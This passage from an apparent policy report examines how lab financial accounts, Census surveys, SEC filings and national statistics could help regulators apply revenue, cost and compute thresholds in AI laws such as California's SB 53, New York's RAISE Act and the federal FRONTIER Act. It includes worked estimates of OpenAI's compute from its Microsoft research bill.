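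The rule covers physical property, so a lab could not apply it to model weights. A lab can capitalise testing under the software rules, but only because testing is part of building the product. Preventing harm would not be enough on its own. The case for treating safeguards like a hull is also weaker, because a hull lasts for decades and a safeguard built for one model may be obsolete within months.

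The US Census Bureau also asked manufacturers directly what they spent on pollution control, every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, and again for 1999 and 2005. For 2005, they reported about $21 billion in running costs and about $6 billion in capital spending, so counting only equipment would have missed most of the cost.

Plants could most easily report environmental costs for equipment fitted at the end of the process, such as a smoke scrubber, because it had no other purpose. The cost was much harder to report for a new furnace that burned less fuel and also polluted less, since the plant had to estimate how much extra it had paid for the environmental benefit. Similarly, an AI lab can report the cost of a misuse classifier more easily than the safety share of a training method that makes a model both more obedient and more useful. Such training methods probably account for more of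 the spending.

A similar survey of AI developers could use one definition of safety spending for every company. The law keeps individual answers to Census surveys confidential, which would partly address the labs' objection about secrecy. But there are so few frontier labs that each could work out a good deal about the others from the total, so the survey would have to include many smaller developers or publish its results late.

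SEC rules, which are separate from the accounting standards, also require listed companies to disclose material capital spending on pollution-control equipment. The same rules cover the material effects of complying with government regulations in general, which would include AI laws. They do not require a lab to report voluntary safety spending.

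## What regulators can learn from financial statements

California and New York place their heaviest AI safety duties on companies with revenue above a fixed amount, and a bill in Congress would add a test based on spending. Regulators therefore need figures that accountants already produce. A listed company's published accounts usually show whether it meets a revenue test, but they cannot show what a single model cost.

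### Thresholds in dollars

California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any company that has trained such a model must publish a report when releasing it. Only a "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a developer whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised this threshold from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

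New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. In March 2026 the state replaced this cost test with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

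SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud rates. A lab's accounts record what the lab actually paid, so they would not have shown whether a model exceeded the cost threshold.

In Congress, the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) looks back over 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The example lab would meet these tests at very different times:

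| Test | When the example lab meets it |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first signed (compute cost) | During Year 1 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 1 February of Year 2 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (revenue) | 1 January of Year 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Never |

Under the two state laws, the lab takes on the heavier duties only after its model has been on sale for a year. The federal test applies 11 months earlier because it is repeated every month and has a much lower revenue threshold. The lab only just qualifies, since its Year 1 spending is exactly $1 billion.

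Because that margin is narrow, the accounting method can determine whether the lab crosses the threshold. The House bill counts spending "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a statute that instead counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures". If that phrase means expenses on the income statement, the lab's Year 1 total would be $940 million, below a $1 billion threshold, because the lab spreads the cost of its data licence over three years. If the lab bought its servers and depreciated them over six years, the total would be $473 million. The House wording avoids this problem, but a lab that uses its servers for both research and customers would still have to decide how much of their price counts as development.

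Revenue also depends on accounting. Suppose a lab's models bring in $550 million through a cloud partner that keeps 20%. The lab's revenue is $550 million if it reports sales gross and $440 million if net, so it could fall above or below California's threshold. SB 53's definitions do not explain "gross revenues".

A revenue test can also miss a well-funded lab with no product. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors have valued at $32 billion. A federal draft from June 2026 exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less even from basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act removed that revenue threshold for basic reports, but a lab with no revenue would still escape the annual audit no matter how much it spent.

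These thresholds could change again. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue and research expense against regulatory thresholds. MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was $79 million, far below California's threshold, and its research expense for 2024 and 2025 totaled $442 million, well below the federal bill's $1 billion. Outsiders usually have no accounts to check for private US labs, because US law generally does not require private companies to publish them. OpenAI's leaked accounts and Anthropic's prospectus are exceptions. Britain requires private companies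 to file accounts, but a US lab's British subsidiary reports only its own part of the business.

### Which costs to count

A cost threshold needs a rule about which costs belong to a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the technical costs that go into the final system, including data preparation and any "teacher" model whose outputs helped train it. It would exclude staff, hardware purchases, free public resources, and work done only to reduce risks to society.

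For the example lab, this gives $400 million for the final run plus $90 million for data, or $490 million in total. Some of the $300 million of exploratory runs might also count, since Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area. The software rules would also let the lab record at most $490 million as an asset, but the match is a coincidence, because that total covers compute, pay and safety testing and includes no data. A regulator therefore could not get the cost of a model from the balance sheet, even if the lab had capitalised it.

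The rule about teacher models closes a loophole that lets a lab train a large model, use its answers to train a cheaper one, and report only the cost of the second. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which they say helped produce V3. New York's original law covered models trained on a frontier model's answers, but the March amendments removed that clause.

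Regulators also have reason to set a cost threshold and a compute threshold, either of which is enough to cover a model. A lab that pays experts to write training data spends a lot of money but uses little compute, while one that generates data with its own models does the reverse. SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if it exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided coverage by staying under either.

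Finally, they would require an auditable report that itemises the purpose, cost and compute of each activity. Financial accounts would help because they limit what a lab can leave out of its itemised costs. If a lab reported spending a total of $500 million on compute for three models, but its audited accounts showed $10 billion of research compute, it would have to explain how it spent the rest.

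### Estimating OpenAI's compute from its Microsoft bill

OpenAI charged $10.59 billion of Microsoft's services to research and development in 2025. Three assumptions turn that into an amount of computing:

- A chip costs $2 an hour to rent. Denain and Wu used a range of $1.50 to $3.00.
- Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in a number format that labs commonly use for training.
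- The chips reach 40% of that speed. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3 models.

At $2 an hour per chip, the money buys about 5.3 billion chip-hours, enough to run 600,000 chips for a year. Chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that rate would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations in those hours, 76 times the threshold in SB 53.

The assumptions above can be checked against Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁸ under the assumptions.

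| Assumption changed | Chip-hours (billion) | Operations (× 10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Rent of $1.50 an hour | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Rent of $3.00 an hour | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Chips reach only 20% of rated speed | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Chips 2.25 times as fast, at $3.00 an hour | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Only 70% of the bill pays for chips | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The 20% row matters because experiments and data generation probably use chips less fully than a long training run does. The rent is the least certain assumption because OpenAI may not pay Microsoft market prices. Even so, a single line of the accounts gives the total to within a factor of about two, though that line leaves out chips that OpenAI rented from other suppliers.

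Regulators cannot work out the size of any one model from the total. If final runs took 9.6% of the total, as Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, they used about 7.3 × 10²⁶ operations. That could be one model at seven times the legal threshold or eight models each just below it. A training run can also start in one financial year and end in the next. SB 53 also adds later fine-tuning to a model's operation count, so a model could pass the threshold in a year when the lab started no new run.

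A test that combines compute and cost becomes outdated as chips improve. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million on the main assumptions, so it would have exceeded SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. On the faster chips at $3.00 an hour, the same run costs $93 million and would have been exempt, although the model would be just as capable.

The estimate would be more useful for a law that limits a company's total computing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, another of the three bills, would let a federal agency require labs to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". A regulator could compare a lab's declared total with the total its spending implies, and ask questions if they differed by much more than a factor of two.

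### What a safety regulator would find in the accounts

Accounts are good at showing how quickly a lab's spending is growing and how much it has promised to buy. Regulators can also use them to work out whom to ask for more information. For example, OpenAI's accounts point to Microsoft, whose billing records should show how many chip-hours OpenAI used.

Signs of financial strain matter to a safety regulator too. A lab that cannot meet its financial commitments has a reason to shorten its tests, and if it fails, its creditors may want to sell the weights to the highest bidder.

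Accounts are much worse at showing what the lab is building. The cost of a model that a lab uses only internally is included in the research total and not shown separately. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. No accounting rule requires a similar disclosure or a separate figure for safety work.

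Accounts also arrive late. A large listed company in the US has 40 days after the end of a quarter to file its report. If it starts a training run on 1 January, the cost first appears around 10 May, within a larger total. A model as short-lived as GPT-5 could be close to replacement by the time the company reports on the quarter in which it launched.

### New expense and segment disclosures

A new FASB rule will require listed companies to show in the notes how much of each main expense line is staff pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory. The rule applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, so a listed lab with a calendar financial year will publish its first breakdown in early 2028.

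Companies can describe whatever is left over in words, without a breakdown in figures. For a lab that rents its chips, that remainder would include cloud fees. The example lab's research line in Year 1 would look like this:

| $ million | Rents its compute | Owns its servers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | 160 | 160 |
| Amortisation of the data licence | 30 | 30 |
| Depreciation, six-year life | 0 | 233 |
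| Everything else | 750 | 50 |
| **Total** | **940** | **473** |

The rule will therefore reveal more about compute costs at SpaceX, which owns much of its hardware, than at a lab that mostly rents. A regulator would learn how much a renting lab pays its researchers, but would have to work out the lab's compute costs by subtraction.

Segment reporting could reveal more. A segment is a part of a business whose results the company's top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, reviews separately. Since their 2024 annual accounts, listed companies, including those with only one segment, have had to publish the significant expenses regularly reported to this person for each segment. If a listed lab's chief executive regularly receives a profit report that separates the cost of training from the cost of serving customers, the lab would probably have to publish the split. However, managers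 could keep the split private by leaving it out of the regular report.

A segment can also combine businesses that a regulator would want to see separately, as SpaceX's AI segment does. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the segment's free cash flow in 2025 at minus $14 billion. Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, and those payments could hide a rise in spending on Grok in the segment's cash flow.

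### SEC letters and gigawatts

SEC staff review the filings of every listed company at least once every three years and send companies letters with questions. In May 2026 the staff asked SpaceX about its contract with Anthropic. The letters are useful because they can make a company explain a particular contract, and the SEC later publishes both the questions and the replies. But the staff ask about what investors need to know, which will rarely include how a lab tests its models. The SEC also waits at least 20 business days after a review ends before publishing the letters, so an AI regulator that relied on them would learn the answers late.

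Physical measures avoid many of the accounting problems. SpaceX reports the capacity of its AI data centres in gigawatts, which doesn't depend on whether the company owns or leases the chips or how long it expects them to last. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt can power about 700,000 of them. On the main assumptions above, they could do about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. OpenAI's research bill from Microsoft would correspond to roughly 0.85 gigawatts. A regulator would also need to know the type of chip, because newer ones do more work per watt, and whether the capacity was running or only planned.

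Companies can also withdraw physical figures that no rule requires. An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of building its first two Colossus II computing clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, but the company deleted the figure from the later version. Morningstar calculates that Anthropic's payments would cover SpaceX's spending on this infrastructure in under a month, or in 2.2 months if the infrastructure had cost twice as much.

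I doubt the $2.7 million includes the chips. A megawatt powers about 700 H100s, which would cost $21 million at perhaps $30,000 each. With chips included, the payback period would be nearer ten months, before the cost of electricity and staff.

### Financial auditors and safety auditors

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material errors under US GAAP. For a loss-making company, auditors often set the limit for a material error at about 0.5–1% of revenue or total costs. Based on OpenAI's 2025 figures, that limit is between $65 million and $340 million. A training run at the 10²⁶ threshold costs about $139 million under the main assumptions, so OpenAI could record one on the wrong line and still receive a clean opinion.

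A safety auditor examines how a lab manages the risks of its models. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies have to choose auditors before the standards exist.

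The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of safety check. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an annual audit of whether a large developer complies with its own published plan. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that someone else wrote, but a lab could pass this audit easily by writing itself an undemanding plan, unless the federal minimum requirements for plans were strict. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their protections were good enough.

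The supply of qualified safety auditors is uncertain. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the new industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later dropped the requirement, and New York dropped its own in March 2026. The federal bill would bar an auditor and a lab from having a financial interest in each other, but the lab would still choose and pay its auditor, as companies do in financial auditing.

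Financial and safety audits would work better together. A safety auditor could compare the chip-hours on suppliers' invoices with the lab's own log of training runs. If OpenAI's invoices covered 5.3 billion chip-hours and its log showed only 4.5 billion, the missing 0.8 billion would be enough for 11 training runs at the legal threshold.

### Data as an asset in national statistics

Government statisticians count data and models as assets more readily than accountants do. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP and national wealth. The new version counts data as an asset if a producer uses it for more than a year. Most companies make data for their own use and never sell it, so statisticians will generally value it at what it cost to produce. Many countries plan to adopt the standard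 around 2029 or 2030.

If the example lab had spent its $90 million on gathering data itself, its balance sheet would show no data asset, but national statistics under the new standard would record an investment of about $90 million. US statisticians already count software and research as investment, so most of the lab's other $910 million of Year 1 spending would add to measured investment in the same year that it caused a large loss in the lab's accounts.

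Statisticians can do this because they apply standard useful lives rather than managers' estimates. Their figures could show a government how much the whole economy invests in data each year, including data that companies collect themselves and expense in their own accounts. But the figures are totals for whole industries, so they cannot show whether a particular lab has crossed a legal threshold.
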